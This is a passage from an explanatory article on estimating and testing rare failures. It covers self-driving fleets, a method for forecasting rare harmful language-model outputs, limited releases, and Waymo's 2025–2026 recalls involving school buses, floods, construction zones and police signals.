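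Koopman argues that fixing each surprise as it appears does little to make a system safer when there are very many kinds of surprise and each is very rare. The two invented fleets below both start with one surprise per 1,000 miles, and their engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise the first time it occurs.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 10,000 | 10 million |
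| Kinds fixed after 1 million miles | 10 | About 950 |
| Reduction in surprises | Practically 100% | About 10% |

Fleet B's engineers make nearly 100 times as many repairs but reduce the rate of surprises by only a tenth. Halving the rate would take them about 7 million miles and 5,000 repairs.

A Good-Turing estimate can help a team tell which fleet its own resembles. Without repairs, Fleet B would log about 1,000 surprises in its first million miles, and about 905 of them would each be the only one of its kind, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be about 90%. For Fleet A, that chance would be practically zero.

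Real fleets fall somewhere in between, and the calculation can be wrong in either direction. Retraining a detector on one unusual costume may help it recognise others, so a single repair can remove several kinds of surprise. A repair can also fail or introduce a new fault. If a team keeps meeting new kinds of surprise, listing and fixing them all will take too long, so the team needs the car to behave safely when it does not recognise a situation, for example by slowing down.

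### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may behave well in a test of a few thousand queries and then receive billions from the public. By the simple formula, a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answers would still be consistent with up to 3,000 harmful answers in a million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small test by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the share of the model's responses that would show a particular harmful behaviour if someone asked the same thing many times. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones rise predictably as the number of queries grows.

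The method converts each probability p to the scale −ln(−ln p), fits a straight line to the highest values and extends it to more queries. Along this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. The next table uses invented figures, with a factor of two thirds.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
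| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Even if testers repeated each of the first 1,000 queries 1,000 times, no single query would be likely to produce the behaviour. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces it about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several undesirable behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

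The forecast will be wrong if the line bends beyond the measured range. The test queries must also come from the same source as the later ones. If the test used ordinary requests and some users then set out to provoke the model, the worst real queries could be far worse than predicted. Developers must name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method can find rare cases of a known danger but not dangers nobody has identified.

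### Limited release and monitoring

A company can run new software in a car without giving it control. The software receives the live sensor data and records what it would have done, while a human or the previous version drives. Engineers then examine the moments when the two disagreed. This exposes the software to real streets at little risk, but it tests the software's reactions better than its driving, because its decisions don't affect the traffic around it. If the new version would have changed lanes and the actual driver did not, engineers can't see how other cars would have responded. The comparison also misses mistakes that the software and the actual driver both make, because they produce no disagreement.

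In a limited release, the software does take control, but in a few cars or on a few streets. This limits the harm a fault can do before engineers find it, and also limits their chance of finding it. If a fault occurs once every R miles on average, a trial of m miles reveals it with probability

**1 − exp(−m / R)**

A trial of 100,000 miles has an 18% chance of showing a fault that occurs once every 500,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet that fault about four times in its first full week. The trial also needs to include the relevant conditions. A trial held during the summer holidays, for example, would provide little evidence about school buses.

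Monitoring has to continue after full release, and operators of large fleets automate much of it. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "Critic" model that Waymo uses to flag poor driving in its records, so that the company can recreate those situations in a simulator and train on them.

Outside the company, the main source of information is the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires from operators of automated vehicles. These cover many crashes too minor for the police to record, and Waymo's injury figures come from them. The reports are less useful for dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, which includes several of Waymo's recent failures.

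### Failures that surfaced in service

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers across a roadway. When a company owns all its cars, a recall is usually a software update it can send to the whole fleet.

The next major recall concerned school buses. US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on too early. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles.

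Driving with earlier releases could not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only with the new one. Waymo deployed that release broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the investigation's record, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

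Waymo validated a fix and had installed it in every affected vehicle by 17 November, but the NTSB is investigating incidents from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after it.

That majority is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was much longer. More cars and closer attention from schools could also have increased the number of reports. To find out whether the fix reduced the problem, investigators need to compare the number of violations per school bus encountered before and after it. The later incidents do show that the behaviour continued after the fix passed Waymo's validation. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March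 2026, though a violation does not always lead to a citation.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting water they could not cross. A test that checked only whether the software detected flooding could have counted this as a success. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions on the day of the incident.

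In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, 2026).

The problem came back in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which summarises press coverage of the recall filings. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a marked construction zone on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the US. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway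 lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 20 November the company was still working on a remedy and that nobody had been hurt.

A second recall that month followed a collision in May. A car recognised a police officer's signal to stop and waited. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the software did not retain the instruction. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. The Uber car in Tempe had a related fault: it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. Testing either system on single images would not have exposed the fault, because both systems lost information they needed to keep from one moment to the next.

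Unlike the wheelchair example, these cases involved familiar hazards: school buses, floods, roadworks and traffic police. Waymo's software responded to at least some of them as intended at first. The failures came from a combination or sequence of conditions, such as when a bus was stopped and the car also judged that it was blocking the bus. A checklist with "school bus" ticked could look complete and still miss this combination.

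The recalls are also compatible with Waymo's low injury rate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, so that fault does not appear in the crash figures. The figures cover only surface streets, so they also exclude the construction-zone failures, which happened on freeways. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that would be intolerable if it continued.

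### Using field data for both training and testing

Developers want to train on every failure found in the field, but doing so leaves none for an independent test of the repair. The company can avoid this by dividing field data into training and test sets before anyone examines the data.

Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 stopped school buses a month. A computer assigns 80% of the encounters to the developers and 20% to a verification team, keeping all encounters on the same route together. The verification team seals its 2,000 encounters, including those where the car behaved correctly, so that it can calculate a failure rate.

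The team can use such recordings to test whether a new version detects buses and stop arms. The recordings are less useful for testing how it drives, because they show what happened when the old version was in control. To test driving, the team needs a simulator or a limited release, followed by a count of new encounters. If the new version encountered 2,000 buses without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.15% per encounter, provided the encounters were independent and representative. With one violation, the limit would be 0.24%.

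A surprise that has happened only once cannot go into both the training set and the test set. Developers could train on it while the verification team stages its own undisclosed variations with a different person, street and time of day. The company could instead wait for similar events to occur after it has stopped collecting training data, but this is too slow for a serious hazard.

Restricting a system also reduces the evidence about it. Once Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways, they stopped encountering closed lanes there. Evidence to support their return has to come from simulation, closed tracks or cars with human drivers on board. If the company bases all of these tests on the construction sites where the earlier failures occurred, it will learn mostly about those sites.
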